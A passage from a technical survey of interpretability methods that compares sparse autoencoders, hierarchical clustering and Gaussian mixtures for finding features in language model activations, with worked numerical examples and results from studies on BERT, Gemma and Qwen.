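With one latent per feature, the strengths add up to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the SAE instead has 25 latents, 20 for combinations of colour and language and five for the roles, the active colour and language latent has strength $\sqrt{16+4} \approx 4.5$, and the strengths add up to about 5.5. With 100 latents, one for each full combination, a single strength of $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6$ is enough. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so the penalty makes the loss lowest for the SAE with 100 latents, which is equivalent to the partition with 100 cells.

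*Sparse autoencoders find composed features*, a forum post from 2024, reported this in a very small experiment. Each input combined one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features, as an object combines a colour with a shape. The SAEs mostly learned the four pairs instead of the four features. Commenters disputed that this was a mistake. One pointed out that nothing in the SAE's training data indicated which features the experimenter had started from. Another calculated that the pairs needed less total strength, by the same arithmetic as above. The experimenter conceded that, at least in the first of the two data sets, the pairs were arguably the true features. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SAEs miss real features, but it does show that the penalty favours learning the pairs.

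*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) considers the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited latents. If two latents are active for some activation, a new latent that points straight at that activation can replace both and lower the loss. An optimal dictionary can therefore have one latent for each ray of data, meaning each direction from the constant vector *b* in which activations lie. This is close to a partition, except that activations at different distances from *b* along a ray share a latent.

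### Splitting and absorption

Problems also arise when one feature implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog" and the word "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines two of these problems in terms of sets of inputs. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones whose inputs barely overlap and together make up the broad latent's inputs. In feature absorption, the parent latent still exists but is inactive on some inputs that belong to the child.

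Feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". The two can be combined to find tokens that start with either form of the letter.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. But latent 6510 was inactive on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar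 amount along that direction.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on that contribution when it named the word's first letter. Setting latent 1085 to zero had a far larger effect than setting any other latent to zero. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model did use the information that "short" starts with S, but the latent that appeared to represent that fact was inactive.

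The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own latent, the penalty on the word "short" is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along their sum reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The "starts with S" latent then has to be inactive on "short", or it would add its direction a second time.

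Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the child's latent took on the parent's direction, and the parent's latent was active only when the child was absent. In language models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. They consider their measure conservative because it counts a case only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, as one would expect if SAEs with more latents and fewer of them active behave more like partitions.

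Dorrell's more general explanation is that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. Splitting removes the conflict by replacing the "dog" latent with one for each breed. Absorption keeps a "dog" latent but limits it to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Either way, the SAE turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, as clustering does by design.

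Dorrell found no violations of this condition among 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2, on the kind of text it was trained on. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on code. The theory covers an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best code, and the tests covered mostly pairs, so this is only supporting evidence. Still, it suggests that a network may contain a hierarchy even if its SAE shows none.

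Too strong a penalty can also lose the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this opposite case, in which apple, banana and pear collapse into one latent for fruit. Suppose that *k* children are present, each active latent costs *λ*, and leaving out what is specific to a child adds $\alpha^2$ to the squared error. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$, and one shared latent costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

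$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried on synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of this value.

One possible remedy is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) allow a child latent to be active only when its parent is, and add a condition that links the two in the reconstruction. They report that this learns parent–child pairs significantly better than existing SAEs do and remains competitive on several standard benchmarks.

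### The geometry built into an encoder

An SAE's encoder limits which sets of activations a latent can pick out, even if the penalty or the number of latents changes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out these limits for three common types of SAE. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant that also sets small positive values to zero. In a TopK SAE, only the k largest latents stay active, which allows more flexible regions, but these still depend mainly on the direction of the activation. TopK also uses the same number of active latents for every concept, however many dimensions the concept has.

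To test this, Hindupur and colleagues placed clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but stayed below about 0.5 on one that no line could separate. In a second experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

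Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE that measures distance, as k-means does. It learns a prototype for each latent and computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It then converts these distances into non-negative weights that sum to one, giving nearer prototypes more weight and distant ones usually zero. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the plane. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its single-class latents were the best for all ten image classes, and some were perfect.

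These results favour distance, but they come from data that suit it. Hindupur and colleagues note that they tested only mutually exclusive concepts. A picture in their data set showed a church or a French horn, never both. In the colour example, the number of cells would multiply for an encoder based on distance, as it does for k-means. The experiments support the broader claim that no encoder is neutral, but they don't show that distance is the better choice for overlapping features.

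### When each assumption fits

A sum of feature vectors describes an activation well when the features vary independently and each adds the same vector whatever else is present. Some evidence suggests that transformers tend to store such features separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total, while tracking every combination takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, compared with the 135 needed if the models had tracked every combination. Larger models gave similar results, so limited capacity alone does not explain the finding.

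Tracking the processes separately loses information if they remain linked once the token is known. Even then, the transformers learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later. The data were synthetic and came from a few neatly defined processes, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to language. But it counts against the idea that a model gives every combination its own unrelated representation.

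A partition fits when the alternatives exclude one another, or when the model gives a combination its own representation. It can also need fewer vectors when few combinations occur. If only 12 of the 100 combinations of colour, language and role appeared in the text, 12 clusters would describe them exactly, while the sum would still use 17 vectors. Neither a flat partition nor an ordinary SAE represents a hierarchy well. The partition puts "labrador" and "dog" in the same cluster or in separate ones without recording that "labrador" implies "dog", and the SAE tends to learn a "dog" feature that fails to activate on some dogs.

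Most real data probably mix these cases. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues allow for both by not counting a multidimensional feature as irreducible if it breaks down into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The colour example has both kinds of structure, since a word has only one colour and one language, but any colour can go with any language. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINO, proposes that activations have this form in general. An activation for part of a rabbit might be the sum of three points, one each from a group of animal types, a group of positions and a group of depths. Each point can be a blend of several members of its group, such as a position between left and centre.

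## Hierarchical clustering, from the bottom up and from the top down

K-means returns a flat list of clusters. If one cluster holds French surnames and another holds Spanish surnames, the list doesn't show that they are closer to each other than to a cluster of semicolons. The user also has to choose *K* before seeing any results. Hierarchical clustering instead builds a tree, in which small clusters join into larger ones until a single cluster contains every activation. The user can look at the clusters at whichever level is useful. Agglomerative methods build the tree from the bottom up by merging clusters, and divisive methods build it from the top down by splitting them.

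### Merging with Ward's criterion

An agglomerative algorithm starts with *N* clusters of one activation each. It merges the two clusters that are cheapest to merge, and repeats this until only one cluster remains. The usual cost in work on language models is Ward's criterion, the amount by which a merge increases *W*, the total squared distance between activations and their centroids. For clusters *A* and *B* with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and centroids $m_A$ and $m_B$, the cost is

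$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\|m_A-m_B\|^2 .$$

Measuring a cluster's squared distances from a point other than its centroid increases their sum by $r^2$ per member, where *r* is the distance between that point and the centroid. The merged cluster's centroid lies on the line between the two old centroids, a fraction $n_B/(n_A+n_B)$ of the way from $m_A$ to $m_B$. Adding the increases for the members of *A* and *B* gives the formula.

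Suppose there are five activations with one dimension each, at 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20.

| Merge | Sizes | Distance between centroids | Cost | Clusters left | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 with 6 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| {0, 1} with {5, 6} | 2 and 2 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 26 |
| {0, 1, 5, 6} with 20 | 4 and 1 | 17 | 231.2 | 1 | 257.2 |

At the third step, the algorithm could instead have merged 20 with {5, 6}, but that would have cost 140.2.

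A dendrogram shows this record as a tree whose leaves are the activations. The height of each join is the value of the linkage criterion for that merge. Cutting the tree at some height undoes all the merges above it. A cut between 25 and 231.2 leaves two clusters, and a cut between 0.5 and 25 leaves three. The user can therefore choose *K* after building the tree and change it later without rerunning the clustering.

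The heights also help in choosing the number of clusters. In this example, two clusters explain 90% of the variance, three explain 99.6%, and a fourth would add only 0.2 percentage points. Three looks like the natural choice here, although real dendrograms seldom have gaps this clear.

A single cutting height may not suit the whole tree, because some branches hold tight groups and others loose ones. Dynamic tree cutting lets the height vary between branches. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) used it to group interventions on Gemma-2-2B, with a minimum cluster size of three, and left concepts that did not fit any cluster unassigned.

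### How the linkage changes the tree

Ward's criterion is one of several rules, called linkages, for comparing clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members, one from each cluster. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster. For the five activations above, all of these linkages give the same tree with different heights.

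Moving the last activation from 20 to 11 changes that. After the first two merges, the clusters are {0, 1}, {5, 6} and {11}. Single linkage joins the two pairs, because the gap between them is 4 and the gap between 6 and 11 is 5. Average linkage does the same, with distances of 5 and 5.5. Ward's criterion puts 11 with 5 and 6, because that merge increases the within-cluster sum of squares by only 20.2, while joining the pairs increases it by 25. The centroids are farther apart in the merge Ward's criterion chooses, but their squared distance is multiplied by 2/3 instead of 1 because one of the clusters has a single member.

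Ward's criterion tends to absorb small clusters early and produce compact groups, while single linkage can produce long chains. If activations lie at 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, each is 1 away from the next, so single linkage joins them all at height 1 even though the ends are 10 apart. A few ambiguous words whose activations lie between two topics could join the topics in the same way. The choice of linkage is an assumption about what a feature looks like, so a finding that depends on that choice deserves some suspicion.

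### The memory problem

A standard implementation computes the distance between every pair of activations and keeps them in memory. A million activations have

$$\frac{10^6 \times (10^6-1)}{2} \approx 5\times10^{11}$$

pairs. At 4 bytes per distance, that takes about 2 terabytes, before any working space. Doubling the number of activations quadruples the requirement.

In practice, software often needs more memory. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, reported that 200,000 activations require about 400 GB, which would scale to 10 TB for a million. They considered single or average linkage to get around this, but noted that each makes its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data.

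Ward's criterion depends only on the sizes and centroids of the clusters, so a program can recompute distances when it needs them instead of storing them. This saves memory but takes more time, because the number of comparisons still grows with the square of *N*.

### From Elman's network to BERT

Clustering a network's activations into a tree is much older than the sparse autoencoder. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. The network read one word at a time and carried its internal state forward. Elman then ran hierarchical clustering on the activations. Nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The verbs divided further by whether they required a direct object, allowed one or took none, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate.

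The training data contained no labels for these categories. The network learned similar activations for words that lead to similar predictions, and these similarities matched familiar grammatical distinctions.

Dalvi and colleagues applied the same idea to BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. Their 250,000 sentences from news articles contained about 5 million tokens, far too many for agglomerative clustering. They cut these to about 210,000 tokens by removing words that occurred only once, closed-class words such as "the" and "of", and tokens with a frequency above 10. When BERT had split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' activations. Then they clustered each layer separately with Ward's criterion and cut the tree at *K* = 1,000.

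They chose this number by trial and error to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. Two standard methods for choosing *K*, the elbow and silhouette methods, did not give reliable results.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, extended the approach to seven models, including BERT. They describe the sampling differently, saying they dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word, which gave 25,000 words with ten contexts each. Either procedure produces a sample very unlike ordinary text. Common words get no more weight than uncommon ones, so the tree is a poor guide to how much of the model's activity each cluster accounts for. A tree built without closed-class words also can't contain a cluster for prepositions,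 even if the model has one.

### Do the clusters mean anything?

Both BERT studies compared the clusters with existing linguistic categories. They counted a cluster as aligned with a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. In BERT's last layer, Dalvi and colleagues found that 30% of the 1,000 clusters aligned with a part of speech, which rose to 50% when they merged the parts of speech into nine broader ones. They also found that 23% of the clusters aligned with a pattern of capitalisation, but only 3.9% with a category from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning.

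In the embedding layer, before BERT has used any context, many clusters contained words that shared a string of letters. Grammatical clusters were more common in the middle and higher layers.

Sajjad and colleagues counted a cluster as aligned if it matched any category in their larger collection. The share of aligned clusters ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, a multilingual model. Part of XLM-R's high score reflects spelling, so the score doesn't show that XLM-R organises language more sensibly. Up to 48% of clusters matched a letter sequence, and multilingual models have many such clusters because these models cut words into smaller pieces.

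Dalvi and colleagues also had three annotators examine 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences in which the words occurred. The annotators judged 243 of the clusters, or 87%, to be meaningful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

One reason for the gap between 87% and 30% is that a cluster had to match an existing tag to count as aligned, while annotators could invent a new label. They ended up with 174 labels, of which 152 concerned meaning. For example, BERT had separate clusters for land, sea and flying animals, but the words in all three would have the same part-of-speech tag, noun. Letting annotators invent labels also makes the test easier to pass, because a person who looks at a list of words for long enough can often think of something the words share.

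To test the tree, the annotators' second task was to judge whether pairs of sibling clusters, which the algorithm would merge with each other, would also be meaningful when combined. They accepted 142 of 187 pairs (76%), with a kappa of 0.64. In one pair, the first cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages and the second held decimal numbers used for money, so their parent was a cluster of decimal numbers.

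This is the best evidence in these studies that the tree is meaningful above the level of its clusters. However, it covers only one level up, and broad categories are easier to name than narrow ones. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs would help show how much of the result is due to the tree rather than to the easier task.

Some clusters revealed unwelcome associations. One grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", although the sentences did not indicate anyone's gender. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the association to BERT's training data. The cluster shows that BERT's activations for these words are similar, but testing whether that similarity affects its predictions would require intervening on the model.

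### Placing new activations

A finished tree contains only the activations used to build it, so placing a new one requires a separate rule. K-means assigns a new activation to the nearest centroid, but this rule fits agglomerative clusters less well. In the example with five activations, the two-cluster cut gives {0, 1, 5, 6}, with its centroid at 3, and {20}. A new activation at 12 is closer to 20 than to 3, so the rule would put it with 20, even though its nearest neighbour is 6, which is in the other cluster.

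Dalvi and colleagues tried assigning words in BERT to the cluster with the nearest centroid, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. They trained a logistic regression classifier instead, which had a precision of 75% on held-out data. To reduce errors, they accepted an assignment only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.97. They then ran the classifier on 2 million new sentences and obtained 997,195 labelled words.

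Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, built this step into LACOAT, a method for explaining individual predictions. LACOAT first clusters activations from the training data with Ward's criterion, using 400 or 600 clusters depending on the task. It then trains a classifier to predict the cluster number from the activation. For an activation *x*, the classifier gives cluster *k* the probability

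$$p(k\mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_k\cdot x+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(u_j\cdot x+b_j)},$$

where the vectors $u_k$ and offsets $b_k$ are learned. The new activation goes to the cluster with the highest probability, and through that cluster it also gets a place in all the larger clusters above it.

Setting $u_k = m_k$ and $b_k = -\tfrac12\|m_k\|^2$ would make the classifier reproduce the nearest-centroid rule exactly. Other values can shift and tilt the boundaries to fit the clusters better. The boundary between any two clusters is still flat, so the classifier will still have trouble separating a cluster that curves around another.

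To explain a prediction, LACOAT estimates how much each input token contributed to it and keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total. It assigns their activations to clusters and shows the user the words or sentences in each cluster. A language model then summarizes what they have in common. The word "trump", for example, can fall in a cluster of verbs, family names or tower names, depending on its context. In a test of whether the model depended on these clusters, altering the activation using the most important cluster changed the prediction in up to 46% of cases.

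### Is the tree better than k-means?

Agglomerative clustering takes so much computation that it should produce better clusters than k-means to be worth using. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compared the two, along with a version of agglomerative clustering that first condenses the data with leader clustering and then builds a tree over the condensed points.

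They first trained BERT further on a tagging task, such as labelling parts of speech, to give the clusters known categories to match. They used 600 clusters and two measures. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag. Coverage is the share of tags that have at least one such cluster. The results below are for parts of speech in the last layer, with a memory limit of 500 GB.

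| Method | Words clustered | Alignment | Coverage | Peak memory | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| Leader, then agglomerative | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-means, same sample | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | – | – |
| K-means, all data | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 14 GB | 9.0 hours |

(Memory and time are averages over the top three layers.) K-means did at least as well on the same sample, and its low memory use let it process all the data, which improved the result. It also did better on a task about meaning. On a task with a complex system of grammatical categories, the leader version did slightly better in two of the three layers tested.

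The test probably favours k-means somewhat. Training BERT to tag words separates the activations for different tags in its last layers, so that a simple classifier can distinguish them. K-means finds compact, well-separated groups most easily, and a model without this extra training may have fewer of them.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, obtained a different result with larger models. They compared k-means with LACOAT's agglomerative clusters and with their own method, which learns a new space for the activations and a set of reference vectors within it. To test a cluster's effect, they removed its direction from the activation that determined the prediction and measured the change in the model's confidence. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the agglomerative clusters had a larger effect than the k-means clusters on all three data sets. For toxic comments, the changes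 were 0.080 and 0.050 respectively. On Qwen2.5-3B, the two kinds of cluster had nearly equal effects.

But LACOAT assigned new activations with its classifier, while k-means used cosine similarity, so some of the difference could come from the assignment step and not from the clusters.

K-means clearly needed less time and memory than LACOAT's agglomerative clustering. LACOAT took about 3.5 hours to cluster 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed beyond that. K-means clustered 500,000 tokens in about 7 minutes with less than 18 GB. On this evidence, the reason to use agglomerative clustering is the tree it produces, because nobody has shown that its clusters are reliably better.

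### Splitting from the top down

Recursive binary k-means builds a tree from the top down. It starts with all the activations, splits them into two clusters with k-means, then splits each of those into two, and so on. Each split lowers *W* by the amount that Ward's formula gives for merging the two clusters again, so both approaches measure a split or merge by the change in *W*.

Bottom-up and top-down clustering can still return different trees, because neither revises its earlier decisions. For four activations at 0, 3, 5 and 8, Ward's method first merges 3 and 5, the closest pair, and has to keep them together from then on. The best first split from the top is into {0, 3} and {5, 8}, which permanently separates 3 and 5.

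| Clusters | *W*, merging | *W*, splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |

Bottom-up merging and top-down splitting each do better at the end of the tree where they start, which suggests using splitting to find a few broad categories and merging to find many narrow ones.

Splitting is much cheaper on large data sets. It never compares activations with each other, only with centroids. The 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose judge test and interventions came up in connection with k-means, used this method to get from 64 clusters to 2,048, by splitting every cluster in two five times over. Finding a place in this tree by following the branches takes 64 comparisons at the top and two at each of the five splits, or 74 in total, whereas a flat list of 2,048 clusters requires 2,048. (The experimenter did use all 2,048 when labelling the full data set of nearly 25 million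 activations.)

Each cluster's label records its path, such as 46.01110 for top-level cluster 46 followed by five left-or-right choices. Removing the last digit gives the parent cluster. The experimenter could also search for a sequence of clusters across neighbouring tokens. A search for the cluster for "was" and "were", followed by one for verbs of inauguration and one for "in", returned the expected kind of passage.

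Earlier research had used clustering to find features in large language models. Hawasly and colleagues had run k-means on Llama-2-7B and its chat version two years before the experimenter's report, and LACOAT had used Llama-2-7B-chat. The experimenter wrote that the closest earlier work they knew of was Rumbelow's more intricate method, and that they knew of no other.

### Good and bad splits

Some branches of the Qwen tree divide sensibly. Top-level cluster 14, for example, consists of nouns. Its first split separates physical nouns from social and abstract ones. At the next level, the physical nouns divide into objects and spaces, and the others into concepts and groups.

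Other splits make no sense. Cluster 2 consists of verbs, and its first split leaves "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. The experimenter also reports other splits that put the same tokens on both sides or produce a cluster with only one word.

Such splits are to be expected, because the procedure divides every cluster five times and k-means with two clusters always returns two, whether or not the cluster has distinct parts. Checking that a split lowers *W* isn't enough, since splitting even a smooth cloud lowers it a lot. If the activations form a bell curve along one line, cutting the curve in the middle reduces the variance within clusters by 64%, although it has only one peak. A better check is to repeat the split on different samples and see whether it falls in the same place.

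The judge test could not detect these problems because it only required a cluster's snippets to stand out from a mix of snippets from other clusters. Both halves of the badly split verb cluster could pass easily, since each consists of verbs. The judge's accuracy was nearly the same with 64 clusters as with 2,048, so the test is little evidence that the lower levels add anything.

The judge did better on clusters than on SAE latents, but the clusters' snippets were the best of much larger pools. Using the smallest clusters would reduce this imbalance but not remove it. With 2,048 clusters, each has about 5,000 candidates, so the best 20 are the top 0.4%, while an SAE latent's best 20 are roughly half of its candidates. A fairer test would draw snippets at random from each cluster and each latent, or take the same top percentage from both.

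The two interventions don't test the tree either, because both used centroids from its bottom level, one for "org" and one for full stops. They show that the model can respond to a narrow cluster, but nobody tried the larger clusters above. If the centroid for all nouns had a consistent effect of its own, that would be better evidence that the model uses the broader category.

### One path for each activation

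A tree adds to k-means a choice of resolution and a series of categories for each activation, from broad to narrow. This suits real hierarchies, such as the person names in BERT, which divide into groups including baseball players and soccer players. But each activation still has only one path from the top of the tree to the bottom, so a tree doesn't solve the problem of several features being present at once.

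The earlier example has ten colours, two languages and five grammatical roles, with one activation for each of the 100 combinations. Ward's method first makes 80 merges that join the roles within each pair of colour and language, and each merge raises the within-cluster sum of squares by 1. The next ten merges join the two languages within each colour and raise it by 20 each. The last nine join the colours and raise it by 160 each. The dendrogram therefore has two large gaps. Cutting it in the lower gap gives one cluster for each pair of colour and language, and cutting it in the upper gap gives one for each colour.

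The three features are independent, but the tree nests languages inside colours and roles inside languages. Colour is at the top only because its vectors are the longest. As with flat clusters, French is spread over ten branches and nouns over twenty.

This happens in the Qwen tree. One of its 64 top-level clusters holds biomedical text. Another holds the word "in", with separate branches for "in" after a verb, at the start of a sentence, and in medical contexts. So the medical topic appears in at least two distant parts of the tree, and someone who looked only at the biomedical cluster would miss some of it.

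The BERT clusters show the same mixture. Sajjad and colleagues could not align some clusters with a single category, and many of these combined several categories, such as a cluster of verbs in different forms that all concerned thinking. For this reason, Dalvi and colleagues let annotators give a cluster more than one label. A cluster of German football players' first names at the start of sentences would get labels for nationality, sport, type of name and position in the sentence.

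It can be useful to know which feature ends up at the top of the tree. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) built trees from CLIP, a model that maps images and their descriptions to similar vectors. They clustered one vector per named class, so memory was not a concern. They point out that a model could group frogs, cats, dogs and horses by biology, with frogs on their own, or by the typical background in their photographs. Grouping by background would be a warning that the model may be recognising animals by their surroundings.

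Comparing centroid differences, as suggested earlier for happiness, can also distinguish a real hierarchy from features that combine freely. If the difference between two sibling clusters recurs in other branches, as French minus English does under every colour, it probably belongs to one such feature, which would be better represented once than repeated in every branch. In a real hierarchy, the differences should be specific to their branch. For example, the difference between baseball players and soccer players should not reappear among the decimal numbers.

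## Gaussian mixtures and the meaning of a soft assignment

A Gaussian mixture gives each activation a weight for every cluster, while k-means assigns it to a single cluster and a tree gives it a single path. Each weight is the probability that a given cluster produced the activation, not a measure of how strongly one of several features is present. In spaces with as many dimensions as a language model's activations, these weights are usually very close to 0 or 1. A mixture is worth the extra computation mainly for other reasons, such as its description of each cluster's shape.

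### The model and Bayes' rule

A Gaussian mixture describes a two-step process for generating activations. The first step picks one of *K* components, choosing component *k* with probability $\pi_k$. The second draws an activation from that component's Gaussian distribution, a cloud with mean $m_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that sets how far it extends in each direction. The probability density of an activation *x* is therefore

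$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid m_k, \Sigma_k).$$

A researcher observes the activation but not the component that produced it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each component. Picking component *k* and then drawing *x* has density $\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid m_k, \Sigma_k)$, and dividing this by the total over all components gives the responsibility of component *k* for *x*:

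$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid m_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid m_j, \Sigma_j)}.$$

The responsibilities for an activation sum to one because the process picks exactly one component. If two components have equal probabilities and the same spherical covariance, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, most of the formula cancels and the odds between them are

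$$\frac{r_1(x)}{r_2(x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\|x-m_2\|^2-\|x-m_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose the means are at 0 and 4 on a line, the variance is 1 and the activation is at 1. The squared distances are 1 and 9, so the odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, and the first component has a responsibility of 98%.

### Expectation-maximisation

Fitting a mixture usually means finding the parameters that make the observed activations most probable. The responsibilities depend on the parameters, and estimating the parameters requires the responsibilities. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two. Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, give the steps:

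1. In the E-step, compute the responsibility $r_{nk}$ of every component *k* for every activation $x_n$, using the current parameters.
2. In the M-step, re-estimate each component from all the activations, weighted by responsibility. With $n_k = \sum_n r_{nk}$, the new values are

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_n r_{nk}\,x_n, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_n r_{nk}(x_n-m_k)(x_n-m_k)^\top, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

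Suppose the activations are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and two equally probable components start at 1 and 3 with the variance fixed at 1. The first component's responsibilities for the four activations are 0.98, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02, so its new mean is 0.66. K-means would assign the first two activations to it completely and move its centroid to 0.5. The mixture's mean is closer to the middle because the activations at 3 and 4 still have a little weight.

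Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and the algorithm converges to a local optimum. The main alternative is gradient descent on the likelihood. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Fair Model-Based Clustering* that EM needs no learning rate, while gradient descent works with a wider range of objectives. Gradient descent also suits large data sets because it can process them in small batches.

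### K-means as the limit of small variance

*Learning Mixtures of Gaussians using the k-means Algorithm* (2009) notes that for identical Gaussians, the only difference between EM and k-means is that EM assigns activations partially. Shrinking the variance removes that difference. With the means at 0 and 4 and the activation at 1, the first component's responsibility changes as follows:

| Variance | Odds | Responsibility |
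|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 9 million to 1 | over 99.9999% |

As the variance approaches zero, the nearest component's responsibility approaches 1 and the others' approach 0, so the E-step and the M-step become the two steps of k-means.

In *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026) calculated how quickly this happens. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all activations, between the squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest centroids. As σ falls, the difference between one soft update and one k-means update shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\Delta/2\sigma^2}$. An activation very close to a boundary makes Δ tiny, so the assignments of a few ambiguous activations can stay soft long after the rest have become hard.

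The limit also shows that k-means treats clusters as having negligible variance. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) describes hard assignment as fitting ever sharper Gaussians to data whose noise stays the same. This biases the result if the real clusters overlap. For example, if half the activations come from a Gaussian with mean −1 and half from one with mean 1, both with variance 1, then with plenty of data k-means splits them at 0 and puts its centroids at about −1.17 and 1.17. Each half has lost the tail that crossed the boundary and gained the other Gaussian's tail, so the centroids are too far apart and the variance within each half is 0.64 instead of 1. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (2013) calls this effect truncation and shows that assigning each activation at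 random, with probabilities equal to its responsibilities, avoids it.

Kulis and Jordan took the same limit for a mixture with no fixed number of components. The resulting algorithm, DP-means, works like k-means but starts a new cluster whenever an activation's squared distance from every centroid exceeds a threshold *λ*. It reduces $W + \lambda K$, so an additional cluster is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than *λ*. DP-means is close to leader clustering, and with both methods the result depends on the order of the activations.

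### Fuzzy c-means

Fuzzy c-means also gives every activation weights that sum to one, but it has no model of how the data arose. Cannon, Dave and Bezdek (1986), in *Efficient Implementation of the Fuzzy c-Means Clustering Algorithms*, describe it as minimising the squared distances to all the centres, each multiplied by a power of the activation's weight. With *q* for the power and $u_{nk}$ for the weight of activation *n* in cluster *k*, the objective and the best weights for fixed centres are

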